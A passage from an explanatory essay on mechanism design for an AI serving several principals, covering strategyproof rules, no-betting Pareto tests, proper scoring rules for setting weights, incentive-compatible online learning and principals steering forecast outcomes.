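But suppose Bob changes his ranking first. There were no colours on which he got everything, and that can't change, so Alice now gets every cake. She still does after she changes her own ranking. Both orders end with the same two rankings but with different plans, which is impossible. Any other plan that includes a split leads to the same contradiction. Bahel and Sprumont prove the general case in their *Online Appendix* by induction on the number of different favourites.

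### What a strategyproof rule does with the cake

A consensual rule can still carry out the original bet. Suppose Alice starts with control of a green cake and Bob of a red one. Alice thinks red is more likely and Bob thinks green is, so they swap, and each expects 27. Neither can gain by lying, because if Bob is willing to swap, Alice's answer decides which colour she gets, and if he isn't, her answer changes nothing.

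The rule uses only which colour each principal thinks is more likely, so a principal who believes 90% has no reason to report 50%. But the rule is crude because it ignores how much more likely they think that colour is.

| Chance of red (Alice, Bob) | Consensual rule: worth to Alice, Bob | Belief-weighted rule, honest reports: worth to Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |
| 75%, 40% | 22.5, 18 | 15, 26 |
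| 55%, 45% | 16.5, 16.5 | 20, 20 |
| 90%, 90% | 3, 27 | 20, 20 |

With forecasts of 55% and 45%, Alice and Bob would both prefer a guaranteed half to the bet, but the rule can't give it to them. With forecasts of 90% and 90%, they have no disagreement to bet on, so Alice is left with the colour that neither expects. Somebody has to start with the worse colour, and Bahel and Sprumont show that no strategyproof and unanimous rule treats all principals alike. If everyone agreed that a coin was fair, tossing it to choose who decides would be strategyproof and unanimous and would treat them alike.

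The belief-weighted rule is unanimous and sometimes splits the cake, so by the theorem it can't be strategyproof. The calculations in the last section showed that particular lies benefit the liar. The theorem also implies that changing the starting weights can't remove every such lie unless one principal gets all the weight.

The same problem affects any rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal plan. Suppose the principals have different favourites and everyone rates some compromise almost as highly as their own favourite. A strategyproof and unanimous rule that shares control between principals will pick one principal's favourite in some states and another's in the rest. Everyone would rather have the compromise in every state, so the plan isn't Pareto-optimal. Only a dictatorship, which gives one principal their favourite outcome in every state, is strategyproof and always picks a Pareto-optimal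 plan.

### When honesty also has to be obvious

Even when honesty is the best policy, people may not see it. To check that a swap rule is safe, Alice has to think through what Bob might say and what each of her answers would lead to. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. The AI questions the principals one at a time, and honesty is obvious if, at every question, the worst possible result of an honest answer is at least as good for the principal answering as the best possible result of a dishonest one.

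Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, applied this standard to Bahel and Sprumont's rules and found that only dictatorship meets it. Their proof starts from the fact that, under each of these rules, a principal who controls some state under one set of beliefs controls at least one state under every set. So if a rule isn't a dictatorship, at least two principals, say Alice and Bob, each control at least one state whatever the beliefs are.

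Suppose they are choosing between a northern, an eastern and a southern site for an airport. Compare two situations in which beliefs are the same and anyone else with a say wants the northern site.

| | Alice's favourite | Bob's favourite | Site in the states Alice controls | Site in the states Bob controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | North | East | North | East |
| Situation 2 | South | North | South | North |

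Suppose that in situation 1, Alice likes the southern site almost as much as the northern one and sees no value in the eastern one. She would then prefer the plan from situation 2. Suppose also that in situation 2, Bob likes the eastern site almost as much as the northern one and sees no value in the southern one. He would then prefer the plan from situation 1.

The rule picks different plans in the two situations, so the answers to some question must differ, and only Alice or Bob can answer differently. If the question is for Alice, answering honestly in situation 1 could lead to the plan she likes less, and pretending to favour the south could lead to the one she likes more. If it is for Bob, he has the same reason to pretend to favour the east in situation 2. Either way, honesty is not obviously the best choice for one of them.

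The proof depends on the AI not knowing anyone's favourite outcome, but with the cake it knows that Alice and Bob each want all of it. Suppose it asks Alice whether she would rather have red than green and, if she says yes, asks Bob whether he would rather have green than red. Alice gets red if both say yes, and green otherwise. If she prefers red, the worst an honest yes can bring her is green, which is what a false no would give her. If she prefers green, an honest no guarantees it, and a false yes could bring her nothing better. Bob is asked only if Alice says yes, and his answer then decides which colour he gets. The consensual rule therefore meets Li's standard for this cake, although it fails when the AI doesn't know people's favourites.

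### Where the theorems stop applying

More rules can also be strategyproof when we know what people want. Alice and Bob never have the same favourite outcome, so the unanimity condition never applies. A robot that always splits the cake is strategyproof because it doesn't use anyone's report.

A better robot could choose between the split, the bet and the reverse bet (green to Alice, red to Bob), making a bet only if both principals expect more from it than from the split. Alice prefers the bet to the split if she thinks red is more than two-thirds likely, and the reverse bet if she thinks red is less than one-third likely. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, the robot makes the bet and each principal expects 27. With 75% and 40%, Bob turns the bet down and each gets 20. Alice has no reason to lie, because a lie can only prevent a bet she wants or lead to one she doesn't want.

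This relies on half a cake being worth 20. Suppose it was worth only 10 to each of them, and that Alice thought red was 60% likely and Bob thought it was 55% likely. Each would prefer either bet to the split, and each would want the bet that gave them the cake if it was red. The robot would have to choose between the bets, and whoever it disappointed could do better by falsely refusing the bet it chose. The simple robot works only if it knows the principals' values well enough to rule this out.

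Bahel and Sprumont also leave out money, so their principals can't pay each other or be paid for accurate forecasts. Payments would allow other rules, but Bahel and Sprumont point out that modern societies don't mix money with voting, and that leaving money out gives rich and poor people an equal say.

Other assumptions in their model make the cake a favourable case. The colour of the cake doesn't affect how the robot can divide it, but people are often uncertain about which options are possible. Suppose engineers will report that either sites a, b and c or sites a, b and d are suitable for an airport. Ann chooses the site in whichever case she thinks more likely, and Bob chooses in the other. Ann ranks the sites d, b, a, c from best to worst, and Bob's favourite is b.

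If Ann says the first case is likelier, the council builds at b in both cases. If she says the second is likelier, it builds at b in the first case and at d in the second. She prefers this, so she will always say the second is likelier. Bahel and Sprumont prove that the rule can let beliefs decide who controls a group of states only if the same outcomes are available in all of them. If every state has a different set of available outcomes, the rule must ignore beliefs.

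A rule also can't use beliefs if people's values can depend on the state in any way. Suppose Alice and Bob share a car, and Alice says she wants the plan that gives her the car when it rains. She might think rain is likely, or she might care more about having the car when it rains, and her choice of plan doesn't reveal which. Only constant rules are then strategyproof and unanimous. Under these theorems, an AI can safely use its principals' forecasts only about things like the colour of a cake, which change neither what it can do nor what anyone wants. Most of the forecasts an AI needs are not of this kind.

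The model doesn't cover decisions that the AI must make before it learns the state. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, a couple can buy home insurance or not, but they can't plan to have it only if there is a fire. Likewise, the security robot from the last section has to choose a shop to guard before anyone knows where the burglars will go.

Nobody in the model can affect which state occurs, either, so the theorems offer no protection against steering.

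### Refusing to bet

A designer could also build an AI that never bets on its principals' disagreements. In the cake example, the robot always splits the cake. Alice and Bob each get 20 instead of the 27 they would expect from the bet, and neither has a reason to lie about the colour.

People disagree about whether Alice and Bob have really lost 7 each. If the same probability of red is used for both of them, whatever it is, the bet is worth 30 to them together and the split is worth 40. The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed adding up everyone's utility with agreed weights, and calling one plan better only if its total is higher under every principal's beliefs. By this test, the split is better than the bet when the weights are equal.

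Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would all prefer it under some single set of beliefs. Nobody has to hold those shared beliefs. The cake bet fails because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to the split.

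Many deals between people who disagree pass the test. In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, and he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. They would still want the deal if both believed Agnes's 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

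Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out that somebody in a bet must be mistaken, and they prove that people who accept trades that fail the test can be exploited. An outsider who sees such a trade can design a bet that the same people would accept from any risk-free starting position. The outsider can charge a fee for it and make a certain profit without knowing exactly what anyone believes.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's case for their test depends on what probabilities are. They point out that people criticise each other's probabilities as unreasonable far more readily than they criticise each other's tastes. They reject the view that probabilities are only a mathematical device for describing people's choices. On that view, a difference in beliefs would be no more suspect than a difference in tastes, and betting on a cake would be as good as swapping an apple for a banana. They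 also reject the view that probabilities are measurable quantities like weights, because people who disagreed could then just correct their errors, and the test would be unnecessary. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities.

Critics have objected to acting on this argument. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks why society should stop two investors from betting with each other if both know exactly what they are doing and nobody else bears a cost. He also asks why a policy should single out beliefs when other things affect people's attitudes to risk too. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* takes a more formal approach, with three conditions for a regulator who may object to trades:

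- The regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If it accepts several unrelated trades of this kind, it accepts them together.
- If it accepts two unrelated trades together, it accepts each of them alone.

Never objecting to anything is the only policy that meets all three conditions, so a defender of the no-betting test would have to give up one of them. The last looks the most doubtful, because adding a harmless trade to one that would be a pure bet on its own can make the package acceptable.

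Duffie's most practical objection is that regulators can't easily tell a bet from a trade that reduces risk. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2015) on his paper, dealers or regulators might have to work out each customer's motives, which would slow trading and make it harder for people to manage their risks.

An AI that refused bets would have a similar problem. It can check whether some shared belief would support a plan without knowing what the principals believe, so they can't influence this part of the test by misreporting their beliefs. But it does need to know their values. If Alice claimed that half a cake was worth only 5 to her, the bet would pass. At a shared 25% chance of red, the bet would seem to be worth 7.5 to her, compared with 5 for half a cake, and 22.5 to Bob, compared with 20. Bob also wants the bet, so he would have no reason to object.

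An AI that refuses bets still needs probabilities for its other decisions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had earlier shown that a restricted form of the Pareto condition leads to averaging everyone's probabilities as well as their utilities. But a principal could still shift the average by exaggerating, as Alice could by overstating the risk of a burglary at her shop. The AI could avoid this by using only its own forecasts, if its principals were willing to trust them over their own.

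## Setting the weights by proper scoring rules

Bahel and Sprumont leave payments out of their model, but an AI with no money to hand out can still reward its principals with priority weight. The belief-weighted rule already does this in a loose sense, but it sometimes rewards a false report more than an honest one. Economists and computer scientists have found formulas that always reward honesty most, at least when the principals care only about weight.

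### Betting weight on a forecast

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, worked out such a formula for people who bet money on their own forecasts when nobody else will subsidise the bets. Each person puts a stake into a pot and states a probability. After the event, the pot goes back to them in amounts that depend on how well they forecast. If the stakes are weight shares, principal i's new share is

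new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + sᵢ − S)

Here sᵢ is the score that person i's forecast earned under a proper scoring rule, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and S is the average of everyone's scores, weighted by their shares. A person's share grows if their score is above S and shrinks if it is below. Lambert and colleagues call this a weighted-score mechanism.

The new shares sum to 1, because the weighted scores add S to the old total of 1 and the rule then subtracts S. No share can become negative, because sᵢ is at least 0 and S is at most 1.

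To see why honesty pays, take i's own score out of the average:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + (1 − wᵢ)sᵢ − the others' scores, each times its share)

Principal i's report changes only sᵢ, and the coefficient on sᵢ is fixed before the event. So the report that maximizes i's expected score also maximizes i's expected share, and under a proper scoring rule that is the honest report.

In the earlier case, Alice has a 20% share and thinks an event is 60% likely, while Bob reports 50%. With the quadratic score, Alice expects to score 0.76 if she is honest and expects Bob to score 0.75, so her expected new share is 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.2016. If she reports 75%, her expected score falls to 0.7375 and her expected share to 0.198.

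| Alice's report | Expected share, weighted-score mechanism | Expected share, belief-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.2016 | 0.205 |
| 75% | 0.198 | 0.208 |

Alice doesn't need to guess what Bob will say, either. Under the belief-weighted rule, her best lie depended on his number.

The table also shows a drawback of the weighted-score mechanism, which is that an honest Alice expects to gain less than a third as much share as she would under the belief-weighted rule. With that mechanism, nobody can more than double their share after one event, and someone with a 20% share can reach at most 36%. If Bob gave probability zero to what happened, Alice can go from 20% to 100% under the belief-weighted rule.

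The cap is hard to avoid. Lambert and colleagues list five conditions for dividing the pot: it always pays out in full, payouts don't depend on who the participants are, honesty is strictly best, a change of report that helps one person in expectation never helps anyone else, and nobody gains by splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast, as a company might try to do by registering its subsidiaries as separate principals. They prove that if payouts vary smoothly with the reports, only weighted-score mechanisms meet all five conditions, though the scoring rule may depend on the size of the pot.

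They also tried a version without the cap, in which each person's payout is their stake times their score, divided by the total of these products. It isn't truthful, because a person's own report affects the total, but they think it comes close in a large group, where one person hardly affects it. The belief-weighted rule also divides by a total, but it uses the stated probability in place of the score, and a small share makes the incentive to misreport stronger. In the earlier calculations, Alice should claim certainty when her share is 10%, because a stated probability is not a proper score. If she believes 60% and says so, her weight is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, and if she claims to be certain it is multiplied by 0.6.

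Lambert and colleagues' further claim, that groups can't gain by lying together, holds only for people who agree with one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a third of the weight, and Alice thinks an event is 40% likely while Carol thinks it is 80% likely. If Alice and Carol both report 60%, their two quadratic scores sum to 0.08 more than if they had been honest, whether or not the event happens. This raises their joint share by 0.9 percentage points and lowers Bob's by the same amount. Alice and Carol can then both gain if they have some way to divide the proceeds.

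### Forecasters who want influence over an algorithm

The people in Lambert's model bet once, but an AI would update its weights after every observation and act on them in between. This is close to a standard problem in machine learning, in which an algorithm gets forecasts from several experts and uses them to make its own. It either takes a weighted average of their forecasts or picks one expert at random, with each expert's weight as the probability of being picked. After seeing the outcome, it updates the weights. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert over the whole run. If regret grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, the algorithm eventually does about as well per forecast as that expert, and researchers call it a no-regret algorithm.

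Most of this work assumed that the experts were honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, dropped the assumption. Their motivating case was FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, gave more weight to pollsters with good records and published its ratings of them. A low rating could cost a pollster business. (They recount that Bayarri and DeGroot had asked in 1989 how an expert should report to someone who reweights experts by their forecasts, but without any guarantee about accuracy over time.)

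In their model, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the report and the event, and each expert wants the highest expected weight. They prove that honest reporting is the best strategy if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule. The belief-weighted rule uses the stated probability as its factor, which is not a proper scoring rule. The factor 1 − η × (squared error), a common choice in machine learning, is one. Here η is a learning rate that sets how quickly the weights move.

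At the time, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. If an algorithm updates experts' weights by absolute error, an expert who thinks an event is 49% likely does best to report 0%. When experts are honest, a simple algorithm that sides with the weightier opinion loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run. When they misreport like this, it can lose four times as much as the best expert. An update based on the spherical score, another proper rule, keeps experts honest and limits the loss to about 3.4 times the best expert's, or 2.62 times with some randomness. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, with selfish experts and absolute error, no algorithm of the usual kinds can bring regret per forecast down to zero, whether or not it makes experts honest. An AI designer can avoid these problems by using squared error.

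Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, thought that the experts in this model should care about their share of the total weight rather than the weight itself. Doubling everybody's weight gives nobody more influence, and the same is true for an AI's principals. Once experts care about their share, even the squared-error factor no longer makes honest reporting their best strategy. Suppose three experts have equal weights and the learning rate is one half. If the first thinks an event is 50% likely and the other two report 0%, the first gets the highest expected share by reporting about 53%.

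Their own rule is the weighted-score mechanism with only a fraction η of each share at stake:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + η(sᵢ − S))

Experts have the same reason to be honest as before. The smaller stake is meant to improve accuracy, because an expert who stakes everything can lose so much share on one bad forecast among good ones that recovery takes a long time. With K experts, T forecasts and a suitable η, regret is at most 2√(T ln K). For 10 experts and 1,000 forecasts, this is about 96, or 0.096 per forecast, on a scale where the worst possible forecast loses 1. No algorithm can improve on this rate for bounded losses in general, even with honest experts.

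For squared error, however, the Hedge algorithm can do much better if the experts are honest, because its regret doesn't grow with T at all. The belief-weighted rule has a similar advantage when we measure loss by the logarithmic score. If we average the principals' forecasts, weighted by their current shares, the probability that this average gives to everything that happened is w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, which is at least wᵢPᵢ for any principal i. So its total logarithmic score never falls more than ln(1/wᵢ) behind i's. With two principals and equal starting weights, that is 0.69 nats over the AI's whole lifetime. So Freeman and colleagues' rule keeps the principals honest partly by learning more slowly which of them to believe.

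They tested how much this matters on forecasts that visitors to FiveThirtyEight had made for American football games in two seasons. Each season had 267 games, and 302 people forecast every game in the first season and 375 in the second. They drew groups from these people at random and ran each algorithm 50 times on each group. Their rule did about as well as the multiplicative algorithm it resembles, and both did worse than Hedge. But every algorithm received the same forecasts, which people had made for a public leaderboard, so the test measures accuracy and not whether the rule would make anyone more honest. If the other algorithms did lead people to lie, they would perform worse in practice than the test suggests.

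### Forecasters who look further ahead

Freeman and colleagues' guarantee is for experts who care only about their share after the next event, but principals who share an AI for years will also care about their shares after later events.

The weighted-score mechanism then gives forecasters a slight reason to lie. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal shares, and Alice thinks each of two independent events is 90% likely. Bob reports 50% for both. Alice's best first report is 90% if she cares only about her share after the first event, but 89.4% if she cares about her share after the second. She expects to gain share on the second event in proportion to w(1 − w), where w is her share going into it, so extra share after a good first result helps her a little less than extra share after a bad one. Reporting closer to Bob's 50% makes her share differ less between the two results. The lie raises her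 expected final share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Freeman and colleagues also found only negligible gains in their examples, and left open whether the gains are always that small.

One response is to accept some misreporting but keep it small. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* considers standard learning algorithms with a regulariser, a term that stops the weights from moving too sharply. With a suitable regulariser, if a forecaster's report is more than some small distance from their real belief, another report would do better whatever the other forecasters say. If forecasters avoid such reports, regret measured against their real beliefs grows like √T over T rounds. The result holds for forecasters who care about any mix of future rounds.

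Rules that make honest reporting exactly optimal took longer to find, and they came out of work on contests. If a contest gives its prize to whoever has the highest score, forecasters have reason to exaggerate. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. An AI that always obeyed the principal with the best record would give its principals the same reason to exaggerate.

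Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a forecaster's reports can lead to only a finite number of results, but there are infinitely many beliefs to report, so some false report must do just as well as the truth. They therefore use a lottery. With two forecasters and one event, the first wins with probability ½ × (1 + s₁ − s₂), which is the weighted-score formula for equal shares with the rival's score in place of the average. Honest reporting remains best even if a forecaster thinks her rival knows more than she does. For many independent events, they hold one lottery per event, give the winner a point, and award the prize to whoever has the most points. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%.

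But the lottery discards a lot of information. *Efficient Competitions* calculates that a perfect forecaster up against 99 terrible ones has only a 2% chance of winning each point. To find a nearly best forecaster among n, the lotteries need a number of events proportional to n log n. For a fixed level of precision, the approximately honest algorithms need a number proportional only to log n, which is as good as counting scores when everyone is honest. The ordinary contest may also be less bad than it looks. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), two forecasters will be roughly honest in it if each thinks they could win but is uncertain enough about winning.

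Freeman and colleagues turned the lottery into a rule for setting weights round by round. They proved that honest reporting was the best strategy for forward-looking forecasters under this rule, but not that its regret per forecast shrank to zero. On the football data it did worse than their simpler rule, especially with many forecasters. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first proof that a rule could have both properties. Before each decision, its algorithm runs a new lottery for every past event. Each lottery picks one forecaster at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on how bad their forecast was. The algorithm then follows the forecaster with the fewest points.

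A forecast can affect only the forecaster's own chance of a penalty on that event, and a penalty never helps, so the best report is the one with the lowest expected loss. However, the algorithm learns from only one forecaster per event. Its regret grows like √(TN) times log T, where N is the number of forecasters, compared with √(T ln N) when the algorithm can assume that reports are honest. Leaving out constants and the log T, the regret is about twice as large for 10 forecasters and nearly five times as large for 100. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest rule must have a similar increase in regret, but they have no proof.

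| Rule | Whom it makes honest | How honest | Growth of regret over T forecasts by K forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers, with squared error | Those who want a high weight, whatever the others have | Exactly | √(T ln K) |
| Freeman and colleagues | Those who want a high share after the next event | Exactly | √(T ln K) |
| *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* | Those who want a high share at any later time | Approximately | √T |
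| Komiyama and colleagues | Those who want a high share at any later time | Exactly | √(TK) × log T |

The last two results assume that forecasters treat the events as unrelated, so that they learn nothing about the next event from the result of the previous one. That is a strong assumption for people who share an AI. Two governments that disagree about inflation will usually disagree about its causes, and each month's figure should change what they expect for the month after. The belief-weighted rule can handle this because each principal's prior covers the whole history at once. Komiyama and colleagues' proof of honesty also relies on redrawing the lotteries before each decision, and an AI that did this could obey one principal in the morning and the other in the afternoon even if nothing had happened in between.

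Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, look for no-regret rules that encourage honest reports when the algorithm follows several experts at a time. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that when the algorithm sees only the forecast of the expert it picks, Freeman and colleagues' version for that setting has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), however it is tuned. An AI that hears from all its principals doesn't have this limited feedback.

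### What the weight buys

These guarantees apply to Alice's weight, but she cares about how much cake she gets. Suppose she and Bob start with equal weights, she thinks red is 75% likely, and Bob reports 15%. The robot updates the weights by the weighted-score mechanism with the quadratic score, then divides the cake as before, so a principal needs more than two-thirds of the weight to get all of it.

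If Alice is honest and the cake is red, her share becomes 0.665, just short of two-thirds, and the robot splits the cake. If the cake is green, her share becomes 0.365 and the robot also splits it. Her utility is 20 either way. If she reports 78% instead, her share on red becomes 0.669 and she gets the whole cake, while the robot still splits a green cake. Her expected utility is then 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5. The lie lowers her expected share, as the theorem implies, but only from 0.5900 to 0.5898.

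Alice can also gain by understating her belief. In the original example, with beliefs of 90% and 10%, the robot makes the bet if both are honest, and Alice expects 27. If she reports 75%, she still gets all of a red cake and now gets half of a green one, so she expects 29. She could gain the same amount under the belief-weighted rule.

Honest reporting is guaranteed only for someone who values each extra bit of share equally. Suppose the AI divides computing time in proportion to the weighted-score shares, and Alice has logarithmic utility. If she and Bob start with equal shares, she believes the probability is 60%, and Bob reports 50%, her best report is 58%. Her best report under the belief-weighted rule was 57%, so the repair brings her only slightly closer to reporting her true belief.

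A designer could make the cake proportional to weight by holding a draw. The robot gives the whole cake to Alice with a probability equal to her share, and otherwise gives it to Bob. Her expected utility is then 30 times her expected share, so honesty really is best, and it doesn't matter how she feels about risk. But look at what Alice and Bob get for it:

| Beliefs in red (Alice, Bob) | Draw with weighted-score shares | Always split | Belief-weighted rule, honest reports |
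|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 15% | 17.7, 17.7 | 20, 20 | 22.5, 25.5 |
| 90%, 10% | 19.8, 19.8 | 20, 20 | 27, 27 |

Each figure is one principal's expected utility under their own beliefs. In both cases, Alice and Bob would be better off if the robot cut the cake in half without asking for a forecast.

The rule can fail to be Pareto-optimal even without the draw. Critch's theorem shows that Pareto-optimality requires the belief-weighted rule, so any other way of moving the weights will sometimes miss a bet that both principals want. In the 75% and 15% case without the draw, if both principals are honest, the weighted-score robot splits every cake, although both would prefer the bet. When the two beliefs mirror each other, as 75% and 25% do, Alice and Bob both want the bet once each is more than 67% sure of their own colour, but the weighted-score robot makes it only once they are more than 83%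 sure.

The order of events also matters under the weighted-score mechanism. Suppose Alice assigns 90% and Bob 10% to each of two events, and exactly one of them happens. The belief-weighted rule returns them to equal shares, but the weighted-score mechanism leaves Alice with 53% if the first event happened and 47% if the second did. The principals have no obvious reason to want that.

### Paying forecasters who have a stake in the decision

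The AI could also reward forecasts with something other than weight, such as money. This wouldn't entirely remove the temptation to misreport, because the principals would still care about what the AI does with their reports. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, studies how much payments can achieve in this situation.

Their example is a city that asks experts how likely a hurricane is before it decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company wants the city to spend more, and one who owns land near the barriers may want it to spend less. Suppose there is one expert, and the city spends $100 million times the probability she reports. It also pays her up to $1 million by the quadratic score, and she privately earns $1 for every $1,000 the city spends. If she overstates the probability by x, she gains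 $100,000 × x from the extra spending and loses $1,000,000 × x² in expected pay. She does best by overstating the probability by 5 percentage points, which makes the city spend $5 million too much.

A larger payment makes the best lie smaller but never brings it to zero. The expected penalty under the quadratic score grows with the square of the lie, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough lie always pays. Wüthrich and colleagues prove a general version of this for any way of paying and any way of turning reports into a decision. Unless the decision is meant to ignore the experts' beliefs altogether, it will be off for some beliefs by at least

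(total size of the experts' interests ÷ budget) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how quickly the intended decision changes with the beliefs. For a city that averages n experts' reports, this is proportional to the square of the slope (the $100 million in the example) divided by n. The numbers above agree with it apart from a constant. If the city had ten experts with the same total interest and the same total budget, it would overspend by $0.5 million instead of $5 million.

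So the city can raise the budget, ask more experts, or make its spending depend less on what they say, which defeats part of the purpose of asking. More experts on the same budget also means less pay for each to do careful work, an effect the model leaves out. Wüthrich and colleagues designed a payment that is most sensitive to a report in the range where changing the report would move the decision most. For a family of decision rules made of straight-line pieces, it comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. In a simulation based on Ugandan loan data, where a lender relied on people's recommendations of borrowers, the payment raised the lender's profit.

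The cake is a much harder case than the flood barriers because the robot's decision changes abruptly. When Alice believes 75%, a report of just over 76.4% is enough to get her the whole of a red cake. That lie is worth 7.5 to her, and under a quadratic payment it would reduce what she expects to receive by only about 0.00019 times the size of the payment. To deter it, the robot would have to offer Alice a payment worth about 40,000 to her, when the whole cake is worth 30. A smaller payment would be enough if the division of the cake changed gradually with the weights, but a gradual division is again not the Pareto-optimal one.

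Wüthrich and colleagues have a more encouraging result about bribes. Suppose the expert has no interest of her own in the decision, but the construction company can offer her a share of its gain. If the city's budget is large enough compared with the company's possible gain, a bribe that changed her report would cost the company more than it was worth, so the company offers none and the expert is honest. This doesn't help with Alice and Bob, who share the robot because each has their own stake in its decision.

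## When a principal can change the event that was forecast

Proper scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs about events they can't influence. But if Alice has red food dye, she can truthfully report her belief about the cake's colour and then dye the cake red.

### Dyeing the cake

Suppose the robot carries out the original bet, so Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. If Alice thinks red has probability q, the bet is worth 30q to her. Dyeing the cake red gets her 30 for certain, so by her own beliefs dyeing it is worth an extra 30(1 − q). Bob is 90% sure of green, so with equal starting weights the belief-weighted rule makes the bet whenever Alice reports a probability of red above 55%.

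| Alice's belief in red | Worth of the bet to her | With the dye | Gain from dyeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 18 | 30 | 12 |

Bob expected 27 and gets nothing.

The less confident party to a bet gains more from steering the outcome. If buying the dye and sneaking into the kitchen lowered Alice's utility by 5 units, she would do it if she were 60% confident in her forecast, but not if she were 90% confident. Bob, who is 90% confident that the cake will be green, would gain only 3 units by dyeing it green.

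Alice's confidence matters less if she can look at the cake before deciding whether to use the dye. If the cake is green, the dye is worth 30 to her whatever she believed earlier, so she would use it at any cost below 30. Her confidence then affects only how often she expects to need it.

She also keeps the weight she gains, so one pot of dye can win her many cakes. If she and Bob agree about the colour of the next day's cake, the robot gives her all of that one too, and it goes on doing so until Bob forecasts better than she does in a later disagreement.

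### Why the rule treats a dyed cake like any other

The "do" in the belief-weighted rule covers only the AI's own actions. Critch's definition multiplies the probabilities that a principal gives to each change in the world, given the previous state and what the AI did. Alice's actions count as changes in the world, so the robot gives her the same credit for a cake she dyed red as for one that came out of the oven red.

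The rule can reward people for predicting their own actions even when nobody intends to cheat. If Bob, rather than the AI, turns on the oven, he gains priority weight relative to Alice, who forecast a cold kitchen because she thought he would leave it off.

In principle, assuming that the priors are common knowledge prevents planned steering. If Alice plans to dye the cake, her real probability for red is 100%. Once Bob knows that, and knows why, his is 100% too. They no longer disagree, so the weights don't change and the robot splits the cake. Alice therefore has to hide her plan to benefit from it, which makes her report of 90% a misreport. But she may have been sincere when she reported 90% and thought of the dye only afterward, in which case no questions about her initial beliefs would have revealed the plan.

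A designer could extend the "do" to the principals' actions. Alice and Bob agree that a cake is certain to be red if Alice dyes it red, so the robot would not change the weights after seeing her do it. She would get half a cake, worth 20, instead of the 27 she expected from the bet. But this works only if the robot knows who did what. Each principal would also have to supply forecasts for every action the others might take.

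### Betting on something one party will do

Another approach is to keep the bet small enough that nobody wants to interfere with the outcome. Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, worked out how small the bet must be and whether two people will reveal their beliefs honestly when they set it up.

In their model, one of two parties will choose between two actions after learning which of two states the world is in. Nobody else can verify the state, so the parties can't bet on it directly, but they can bet on the action, which everyone can see. Each has a private belief about the state and wouldn't change it on hearing the other's. One of their examples is a fashion retailer who agrees to pay a supplier a penalty if the season's order is too small. The two are in effect betting on demand, and the retailer may order more than customers want to avoid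 the penalty.

Say that Alice is the retailer and Bob the supplier, and that Alice's profits, before any bet, are these:

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 100 | 60 |
| Low demand | 10 | 50 |

Ordering the wrong amount costs Alice 40, whether demand is high or low. She thinks high demand is 70% likely, and Bob thinks it is 30% likely. They agree that he will pay her 20 if she places a large order and that she will pay him 20 if she places a small one. Each expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8.

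If demand turns out to be low, a small order leaves Alice with 50 − 20 = 30, and a large one leaves her with 10 + 20 = 30, so she has no reason to cheat. If they had bet 30 each way, the small order would leave her with 20 and the large one with 40, so she would place a large order whatever the demand. Bob would then be certain to lose 30, and he would refuse the bet if he foresaw this.

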